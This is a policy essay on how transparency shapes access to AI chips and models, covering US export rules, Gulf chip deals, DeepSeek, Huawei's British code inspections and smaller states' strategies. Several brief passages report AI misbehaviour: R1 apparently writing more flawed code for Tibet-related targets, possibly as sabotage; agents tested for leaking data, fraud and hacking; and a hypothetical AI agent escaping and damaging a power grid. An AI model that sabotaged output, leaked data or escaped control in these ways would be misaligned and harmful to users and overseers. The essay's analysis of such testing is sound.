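The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, which BIS never enforced. For the next 18 months the United States relied on older licence requirements and individual deals. A Chinese company needed a licence to buy advanced chips anywhere in the world, as guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in May 2026. One gap was that it could rent the same chips from a data centre abroad without a licence.

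A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An Nvidia H200 chip counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. Operators must find out who ultimately owns their customers, and those already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

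The same rule requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sales, but a Malaysian company that offered identical reports would still need a licence.

### What the Gulf states gave and got

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in trading commitments for chips. In 2024 the Biden administration let Microsoft sell advanced AI technology there on strict terms. One required G42, a state-run Emirati AI company, to cut its ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers, according to CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*.

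When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced a technology framework and a data-centre campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The US Commerce Secretary said American companies would operate the data centres (The National's *UAE-US AI campus announced as Trump visits Abu Dhabi*, 2025). The UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to America's and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own. Unnamed sources said the UAE might import 500,000 advanced chips a year (Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*).

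Deliveries started much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $1 billion by KFGO's estimate. Each allotment is about 7% of the chips a one-gigawatt data centre needs. The Saudi crown prince, who was visiting Washington at the time, promised to raise his country's planned investment in the United States from $600 billion to nearly $1 trillion.

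Outsiders know much more about what the Gulf states received than about what they disclosed.

| Term | What is public |
|---|---|
| First approvals | Up to 35,000 chips for each company |
| Investment in the United States | The UAE's promise to match its own data centres, and the Saudi total |
| Security and reporting requirements | That they are "rigorous" |
| Checks on compliance | That BIS will monitor it, but not how |

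The last two rows come from the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (Middle East Institute, January 2026) urged the department to publish the requirements so that other buyers would know what to offer. The UAE's embassy advertises the partnership as a "gold standard", but it is hard for other buyers to copy while the requirements are unpublished.

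In July 2026 the UAE got much better terms, which let its government, G42 and G42's affiliate Core42 buy advanced chips without a licence. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) cites the UAE's export controls and its cooperation with an American export control officer stationed there, which are forms of transparency. But it also cites the UAE's help against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* describes the wider access as a reward for wartime support. G42 and Core42 have until April 6, 2027 to become American companies, after which they would have to apply again to keep their status.

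Critics suspect other motives for the rule. BIS also promised to look favourably on applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm. MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company linked to the Trump family, and Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that the Commerce Secretary testify about the rule (ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026)). Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, find it unclear what the United States got in return.

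### Selling to a rival

China can buy some American chips too, on stricter terms. Since January 2026 BIS has considered applications to sell it the H200 and similar chips case by case, where it previously presumed it would refuse. The conditions, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), require disclosure from both ends of the sale:

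- An independent American laboratory tests samples from each shipment, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter says.
- The exporter reports how many of the chips it has sold in the United States, and may send China at most half that number.
- The buyer screens its own customers, and the application names any remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

Chips can be moved after a sale, so the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location checks for exported AI chips. One method is to time a chip's reply to a server in a known place. The server sends a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 5 milliseconds of sending the number, the round trip is at most 1,000 kilometres.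 The chip is therefore at most 500 kilometres away and cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because a busy network also causes delays.

A chip that reports its location to an American company reassures Washington, but Beijing sees it as a possible tool for spying. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American calls for chip tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and argued that building them in would help hackers.

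Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. The backdoor allegation was probably not the only cause. The United States had blocked H20 sales between April and July, and China wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. The US Commerce Secretary had also boasted that China was getting only America's fourth-best chip. Nvidia might have lost the sales even if it had shown the regulator the chip's full design.

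In December 2025 Nvidia announced location software that customers can choose to install, and said it would publish the code. Beijing has more reason than Washington to be reassured by this, because customers could check what the software reports but smugglers would not install it.

### DeepSeek and the limits of open weights

DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, but several governments restricted its products within weeks. Italy's data protection authority asked what personal data the company collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Australia and Taiwan banned its products from government systems.

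These restrictions were mostly about the app, which sends what users type to servers in China. People can't learn anything about those servers from the weights, but they can avoid sending data there by running the model on their own computers. Open weights therefore made the model acceptable to some institutions that objected to the service. Microsoft forbade its employees to use DeepSeek's app but offered R1 to customers on Microsoft's own servers. The Czech cybersecurity agency warned against DeepSeek's products in July 2025 but made an exception for open models that run locally without contacting the company.

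They also let outsiders find new reasons for distrust. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time in ordinary tests, but 27% of the time when told that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this might be an accidental result of training, but nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to rule out deliberate sabotage.

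Disclosure can restore access to a consumer market, as DeepSeek's case in South Korea shows. The country's privacy regulator had DeepSeek's app withdrawn from app stores in February 2025. The app returned in April, after the company admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, revised its privacy policy and gave users more control over their data. The regulator had asked for specific changes that it could check, whereas governments that feared Chinese influence over the company had no comparable list of changes to request.

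### Ten years of reading Huawei's code

Britain's experience with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, is the longest test of whether a company can earn a government's trust by letting it inspect a product. The case concerns telephone networks, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury to examine the equipment it sold to British networks. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who were British citizens with security clearance. They could read Huawei's source code. From 2014 a board led by a senior official from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, oversaw the work and published annual reports.

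The centre found poor engineering. In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance about Huawei's equipment. Its 2019 report described a product that contained 70 full copies of a common security program, in four different versions, so fixing one copy might leave others vulnerable. British officials did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects. More fundamentally, the centre often could not turn the source code into exactly the software running in British networks, so it could not be sure it was reading the right code.

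Britain nevertheless gave Huawei a limited role in January 2020. It banned the company from the most sensitive parts of 5G networks and capped its share of the rest at 35%. In May the United States cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. British security officials concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its equipment around unfamiliar parts, and that they could no longer vouch for it. In July the government told networks to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and to remove what they had by 2027.

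The centre's access therefore helped inspectors find faults but could not protect Huawei from American sanctions. The United States was also pressing Britain to exclude the company, and many members of Britain's governing party wanted the same. Australia had effectively excluded Huawei two years earlier, arguing that some suppliers might have to obey a foreign government. Inspecting source code cannot rule out that risk, because a company can send out a harmful update long after inspectors have approved the original.

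The same objection applies to AI. State B's regulators would need to test every version of a model from State A, and to trust that nobody in A would order the release of a harmful one during a crisis.

### When trade agreements forbid the question

Some trade agreements limit a government's power to demand source code. The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement in force since 2018, bars its members from demanding the code of mass-market software as a condition for importing, selling or using it. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, extends the protection to the algorithms in the code. Software companies wanted these clauses because they feared governments would pass their code to local competitors.

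Suppose State C has signed such an agreement with State A. C cannot require A's companies to show their code to C's engineers before selling customs software. But the North American agreement lets a regulator or a court demand code for a specific investigation, if it keeps the code confidential. C could therefore demand the code to investigate why the software had wrongly held 500 containers. It could also ask for the code if its own customs service were buying the software, because the agreement's digital rules do not cover government purchases. The CPTPP clause excludes software for critical infrastructure, so it would not have prevented an arrangement like the one in Banbury.

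The clauses probably restrict AI regulators less than they appear to. They do not forbid testing a model, and a government can learn more from tests than from reading the code that runs the model. Most of a model's behaviour depends on its weights, and lawyers could argue about whether weights count as source code or as an algorithm. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it. Such a request is closer to a specific investigation than to a condition for entering the market.

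The United States has changed its position on such clauses. In October 2023 it stopped supporting one in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying it needed room to regulate its own technology companies. But its October 2025 trade agreement with Malaysia bars Malaysia from making American companies hand over source code as a condition for doing business. A year later the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia. So it can demand information from Malaysian chip buyers that Malaysia agreed not to demand from American software sellers.

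### Does transparency buy access, or does alignment?

G42 had little choice about what to disclose. Any company that wanted American chips had to accept American terms, whether or not it planned to divert the chips, so G42's agreement is weak evidence of good intentions. The inspections and reports that follow are better evidence, but they give information to BIS and not to the UAE's neighbours. The published terms also give the UAE no matching right to inspect data centres in the United States. Z.ai and DeepSeek, by contrast, chose to publish their models' weights, and every government could learn from them.

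A company's access depends on its nationality as well as its willingness to report. In the five countries covered by the November 2026 rule, American companies can avoid needing a licence by reporting, but local companies cannot. BIS may reasonably think that it can more easily punish an American company for false reports. The demand that G42 become American follows the same logic, since ownership gives the United States power over the company that inspections do not.

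In November 2025, Emirati and Saudi companies received the same number of chips, under requirements that the Commerce Department described in the same words. Eight months later, only the UAE gained licence-free access. It may have had a better record on export controls, but its wartime help explains the difference at least as well. While the reports stay secret, nobody outside the two governments can tell how much each mattered.

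Political alignment is not the whole explanation either. China is America's main rival, but Chinese buyers can still apply for H200s if a laboratory tests the chips and the buyers identify their remote users. Those checks can show what a chip does and who is using it, which is most of what BIS wants to know about an older chip. BIS still presumes that it will refuse applications from China for the most advanced chips, whatever the buyer discloses.

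By the earlier formula, disclosure helps when checks can reveal what the seller mainly worries about, such as a missing chip, and a mistake would do only modest harm. It helps less when the worry is what a foreign government might order later. In that case, a friendly state can get access with fewer checks than a hostile one would need, and may have to disclose very little. The fairest test of disclosure would be a state outside both camps that accepted the full 2024 terms, including published reports and regular inspections, but offered no investment or military help. None of the buyers described here meets these conditions.

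## What smaller states gain and risk by being transparent

Most states, like State C, buy frontier AI instead of building it. C has fewer military AI secrets to protect than A or B and usually relies more on trade, so it should lose less by being open and could gain more. But C has little power to demand openness in return, and few officials who can judge what other governments say about their AI. Its suppliers also hold most of the information about the AI systems it uses.

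### What the supplier never told the buyer

Suppose a company in A sells C's navy a system that sorts radar contacts into friendly and hostile. A neighbour asks C how often the system mistakes a fishing boat for a warship. C's officials have a manual and one accuracy figure from the supplier. They do not know which boats the company tested it on, and the company has updated the software twice since then. They can honestly say only that they don't know, because the supplier never told them.

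The AI companies that had accidents in the summer of 2026 could at least search their own test records, but C cannot do the same because the records are in A, whose government might forbid the company to share them. The contract may also stop C from publishing the little it knows.

In *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, Argüello (2026) expects most states to buy or license military AI, and warns that a state may think it is acquiring a capability when it is "importing dependency". Before signing, a buyer should ask which country's laws bind the supplier, what data the supplier can see, who controls remote updates, and whether the buyer may audit the system. It should also keep a list of the models it uses, with their versions and suppliers. Argüello draws these lessons from nuclear safety and safeguards, so they apply to AI by analogy.

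A small buyer may not be able to get such terms. To use invented numbers, suppose C's contract would earn the supplier $10 million, but letting auditors in would cost it $30 million in staff time and exposed trade secrets. The supplier would rather lose the sale. If five states like C bought together and shared one team of auditors, their contracts would earn the supplier $50 million, and it would accept. Sharing a team would also help with the shortage of staff.

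### Reputation, standards and neutral ground

*Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025), a study of transparency in military AI, lists benefits for developing countries that include showing good faith, attracting investment and outside finance, building stronger institutions, and playing a larger part in international governance. The list comes from earlier work on transparency in general. The evidence on government bonds gives some support to the financial benefits, but nobody has measured them for AI.

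C can gain influence over standards without much military or economic power. If C publishes a good test for customs software, other governments may adopt it because copying a test is easier than designing one. Their suppliers would then have to pass C's test.

C could also host tests for A and B, which might each trust C more than they trust each other. Suppose hosting earns C 10 a year and should last ten years, and A offers C 40 to falsify one result. C would lose 100 in future income if B found out, so it stays honest as long as it expects more than a 40% chance of discovery. A small state may therefore make a good host because the work matters so much to it, but only if its procedures are open enough for others to detect cheating.

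### What Singapore has done

Singapore has pursued all three benefits. In 2019 it published an AI governance framework that industry groups have used as a template. In 2022 it launched AI Verify, a set of tests that companies can run on their own AI systems, and it later made the software open source. Project Moonshot, released in 2024, serves a similar purpose for language models.

Singapore has also collected evidence that American and Chinese developers may lack. In late 2024, its media and technology regulator and Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit, held a red-teaming challenge, in which people try to make a model misbehave. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes it as the first multilingual and multicultural red-teaming exercise to focus on the Asia-Pacific. The results helped Singapore build new tests for harms that depend on language and culture.

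In April 2025 Singapore hosted a meeting of more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including the United States and China. They produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for assessing the risks of AI, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of them after release. The Consensus also noted that rivals can share some safety research without giving up much advantage, as Boeing and Airbus do with aviation safety. It contained no government commitments. A new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), cites guidance from both CAISI and a Chinese state research academy.

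Bringing researchers from both rivals together is an achievement when their governments barely talk about AI. But Singapore has mostly been open about how to test AI, and a neighbour can't learn from these projects what AI Singapore's own army has. Singapore gained its reputation as a tester while revealing few secrets, so that reputation is weak evidence that a small state would benefit from revealing more sensitive information.

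### Who does the work in joint tests

Singapore also belongs to a ten-member international network of government AI institutes, along with Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United States. The network has published three joint tests. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) went through the records to see what each member had contributed.

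| Test | Subject | Leaders | Kenya's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | A pilot | United States, Britain and Singapore | Not recorded |
| February 2025 | Safety in ten languages, and cybersecurity | Singapore, for the language tests | Labelled and analysed the answers in Kiswahili |
| July 2025 | Agents that might leak data, commit fraud or hack | Britain, Singapore and Japan | Wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and helped to analyse the hacking tests |

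*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes Japan as a leader of the third test.

The tests found problems that an English-speaking laboratory could easily miss. In Kiswahili, models sometimes responded to a harmful request with a disclaimer and then gave part of the instructions anyway. In the third test, the network used AI to score the agents' behaviour, and the scores were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A developer that relied on AI scoring in those languages could think its model was safer than it was.

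In all three tests, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages on its own platform. Kenya's part grew from labelling answers to writing tasks, but the reports do not record it running a model in any of the tests. Kenya could therefore help find a problem without being able to check later whether the developer had fixed it.

Money is not the whole explanation, because the records do not show Canada running a model either, while Australia, France, South Korea and the EU ran models without leading. Adan and colleagues stress that documents cannot show whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles or had no alternative.

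Adan and colleagues also examined 12 projects that evaluated AI for African languages, users or institutions. African teams were highly independent in only two, and in both they controlled the design of the tests and the computers and money needed to run them. Teams that controlled only the design were at most partly independent. This is partly true by definition, because the study's measure of independence includes the ability to run and repeat tests.

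Independent work can be inexpensive, though. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, needed only about 20 hours of computing on advanced chips for one study of speech recognition. Testing whether a frontier model could help with a cyberattack would take much more computing power, and would also require the developer's permission if the model was closed.

Smaller states can also test AI systems without a great power. South Korea and Singapore jointly tested whether AI agents leaked confidential data in simulated workplaces. BABL AI's *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* reports that leaks often happened because an agent misunderstood the context or invented details, and that human and automatic judges sometimes disagreed.

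The network may be losing momentum. The United States did not take part in the third test. In late 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Adan and colleagues found no joint test published since then.

### Turning opacity into influence

Some states might gain more from keeping others uncertain about their AI. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) starts from the fact that AI is hard to understand even for people who have a model's weights. When two states cannot check each other's AI, they have to rely on audits, certificates and rules, which gives influence to whoever runs them. Tran calls the states best placed to gain this influence "technological swing states" and describes three. Such states have real technical ability and ties to both great powers, but cannot impose rules on anyone.

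| State | Strategy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Delay, and keeping several options open | It obtained exemptions from American export controls so that its companies could keep supplying their chip factories in China |
| Singapore | Selective alignment, meaning cooperation with different powers on different tasks | It uses certificates and audits to connect the ethical principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), international technical standards and Southeast Asian data-protection rules |
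| India | Mediation between competing ideas of what AI rules are for | It used its G20 presidency in 2023 to shift the discussion from security towards development |

South Korea's influence seems to come more from chips than from opacity. It makes over 60% of the world's memory chips, by Tran's figures, and would be just as hard to replace if everyone understood AI perfectly. The exemptions also required some openness, because approved buyers under the American scheme must accept visits from US officials. They gave limited protection, since the United States announced in August 2025 that it would withdraw them. Tran also counts South Korea's place in the top tier of the AI Diffusion Rule as insulation, but the United States dropped that rule before enforcing it.

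The Singaporean case fits the theory better, because companies and governments use procedures that Singapore designed. However, Tran does not identify a decision that the United States or China made differently because of a Singaporean audit. India helped put development on the agenda, but a country of more than 1.4 billion people can get a hearing even when the technology under discussion is not opaque.

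Tran looks only at states that seem to have succeeded, so the cases cannot show how often ambiguity fails. Tran acknowledges that the paper is an initial exploration without a complete theory of cause and effect, and does not assume that the three governments planned their strategies.

Tran's argument is also less opposed to openness than it first appears, because all three states are open about how they check AI but somewhat vague about whose side they would take. Singapore publishes its tests but avoids choosing between the United States and China. South Korea has passed a law on managing the risks of high-impact AI, and is a military ally of the United States while selling more than half of its exported chips to China. India publishes its national AI strategy while working with both the American-led Quad and the developing world.

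### A hub, an importer and a threatened neighbour

Whether C should copy this combination depends on its situation. The three examples below use invented numbers and rest on simple models.

In the first example, C is a trading hub whose data centres and ports serve both A and B. Each rival's business is worth 50 to C, and each will leave if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that C will pass its data to the other. Without audits, each puts the chance at 20%. Audits open to both would lower that estimate to 5%. If C openly sides with A, A trusts it with or without audits, and B leaves.

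| | No audits | Audits open to both rivals |
|---|---|---|
| C sides with A | 50 | 50 |
| C does not take sides | 0 | 100 |

A smaller state's best choice is to combine ambiguity with openness. Ambiguity without openness is the worst choice, because neither rival trusts the state. The combination fails if one rival insists that the state choose a side, as the United States did when it made the Emirati company G42 cut its ties with Chinese technology firms.

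In the second example, C buys all its chips from A, which fears that some will reach B. Using the earlier numbers, A will sell without checks only if C's goodwill is worth more than 10. South Korea can offer that much because A needs its memory chips. An ordinary importer has less to offer, so it has to reassure A by showing who uses the chips. Hinting that it might side with B would only make A more suspicious.

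But the importer should be careful about what else it reveals. If A learns that C's hospitals would close without the chips, A can demand a higher price or a political favour. C can let A count the chips and check who the customers are without explaining how badly it needs the chips.

In the third example, C faces a stronger, hostile neighbour, B, which does not know whether C's AI-guided defences are strong or weak. B would gain 30 by attacking if the defences were weak and lose 50 if they were strong, so it attacks if it thinks the chance that they are strong is below 37.5%.

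| B's initial estimate that C's defences are strong | If C says nothing | If C proves they are strong | If C reveals they are weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | B does not attack | B does not attack | B attacks |
| 20% | B attacks | B does not attack | B attacks |

If B initially thinks there is a 50% chance that C's defences are strong, ambiguity protects C even when they are weak. A strong C does not need to prove its strength, so B cannot take silence as a sign of weakness. If B initially puts the chance at 20%, a strong C should offer proof, so B can take silence as a sign of weakness and a weak C no longer benefits from it. Ambiguity therefore deters B only if B already thinks C's defences are reasonably likely to be strong.

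Keeping its capabilities secret is risky for a smaller state. Iraq's experience shows that a stronger state may attack because of what it imagines the smaller one has. The stronger state may also strike early if it expects the smaller one's defences to improve. And the smaller state may be unable to keep the secret, because a foreign supplier could advertise that it sold those defences.

When C does decide to prove its strength, it should show results without revealing its methods. Marijan warns that too much detail about how a military system works could help an enemy poison its data or interfere with it. None of this gives C a reason to hide how it uses AI in hospitals or customs offices, where openness may attract investors and reveals little of military value to B.

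### What smaller states asked for at the United Nations

Every state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, so smaller states can win there. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI on December 24, 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN's disarmament office. The resolution, which the Netherlands and South Korea had proposed, affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked governments for their views.

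A year later the Assembly voted on a second version and two related texts. The figures come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

| Resolution, December 2025 | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI and international peace | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| AI in the command of nuclear weapons | 118 | 9 | 44 |

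The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against all three. Britain and France also opposed the nuclear text, which demanded human control, although they had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of their own nuclear decisions.

The military AI resolution did little more than arrange informal talks in Geneva. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States had supported the 2024 version. In 2025 it opposed the resolution, saying it would reject all UN efforts "to assert control over AI".

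The talks took place in June 2026. Separate negotiations on autonomous weapons ended that November with an agreement to keep talking, though opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia had weakened it (CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). So smaller states can put military AI on the agenda, but outvoting the states with the most advanced systems does not make them disclose anything.

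*Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), a report by the UN Secretary-General, reproduces submissions from 31 states, including China and Russia but not the United States or any state in sub-Saharan Africa. According to its summary, which does not attribute views to individual states, governments worry about AI that nobody can explain, a growing technological gap between countries, and too much reliance on outside suppliers. They ask for shared knowledge, technology transfer and training, and some object to discriminatory export controls.

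Four of the submissions show how differently states understand transparency:

- Argentina wanted "verifiable safeguards" and help to close technological gaps, but opposed early rules that might stop countries from developing legitimate defences. It later abstained on the military AI resolution and voted against the nuclear one.
- Singapore said that developers should document their work well enough for others to explain how a system behaves. It also cited a promise by Southeast Asian defence ministers to exchange information about military AI.
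- Spain wanted the relevant personnel to understand the systems they use and all interested parties to have a general understanding of them. It also wanted recognised bodies to certify them.
- Switzerland warned that an AI system might mistake routine troop movements for preparations to attack, and that a commander who could not see its reasoning might follow bad advice.

These are mostly requests for what Marijan calls internal transparency, where an army understands its own systems. External transparency, where a state tells others about its systems, gets much less attention. The American-led Political Declaration also emphasises internal transparency, since it asks states to make military AI transparent to their own defence staff.

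The Secretary-General recommended that regional organisations develop their own transparency measures. That would suit smaller states, since neighbours of similar size can offer each other equal access, which a smaller state cannot expect from a larger one. States that buy their AI may still need internal transparency first, because they cannot tell their neighbours what they do not know about their own systems.

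### Would openness by the great powers help?

Suppose a large state publishes the results of its AI safety tests. A smaller state cannot repeat the tests and has nothing comparable to offer in return. It can still learn something from the results if a rival of the large state is able to check them and wants to prove them wrong.

Say C initially thinks there is a 50% chance that A's claim is true. B objects to 90% of A's false claims and, out of spite, to 30% of its true ones. If B stays silent, C can raise its estimate to about 88%. But C learns nothing from B's silence if B objects to 90% of A's claims whether they are true or false, or if the rivals have agreed not to embarrass each other.

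Publishing a model's weights would help C more, because C could then test the model itself, as Japan did with GLM-5.3, or ask another smaller state to test it. Private exchanges between the great powers would help C much less. If one of A's AI agents escaped and damaged C's power grid, A would warn B through the incident channel that the United States and China have agreed to set up, but nothing would oblige A to warn C.

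Some openness could hurt smaller states. If A publishes a flaw in widely used software, B may fix its computers within days while C takes months, during which criminals can use the flaw. C would be safer if A warned it privately first and sent engineers to help. Proof of a great power's military strength might prevent a war that C would lose, but it would also let the stronger state demand more from C.

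In return for such help, C can offer reports of AI failures. A's companies want to sell AI in Kiswahili, Telugu and hundreds of other languages in which their own tests work badly, and C's hospitals and customs offices will see failures that never occurred in A's laboratories. C could share its reports on condition that A tells it about accidents and updates that affect C's systems. A can check many of the reports by running the same prompts, and it will want more of them with every new model.
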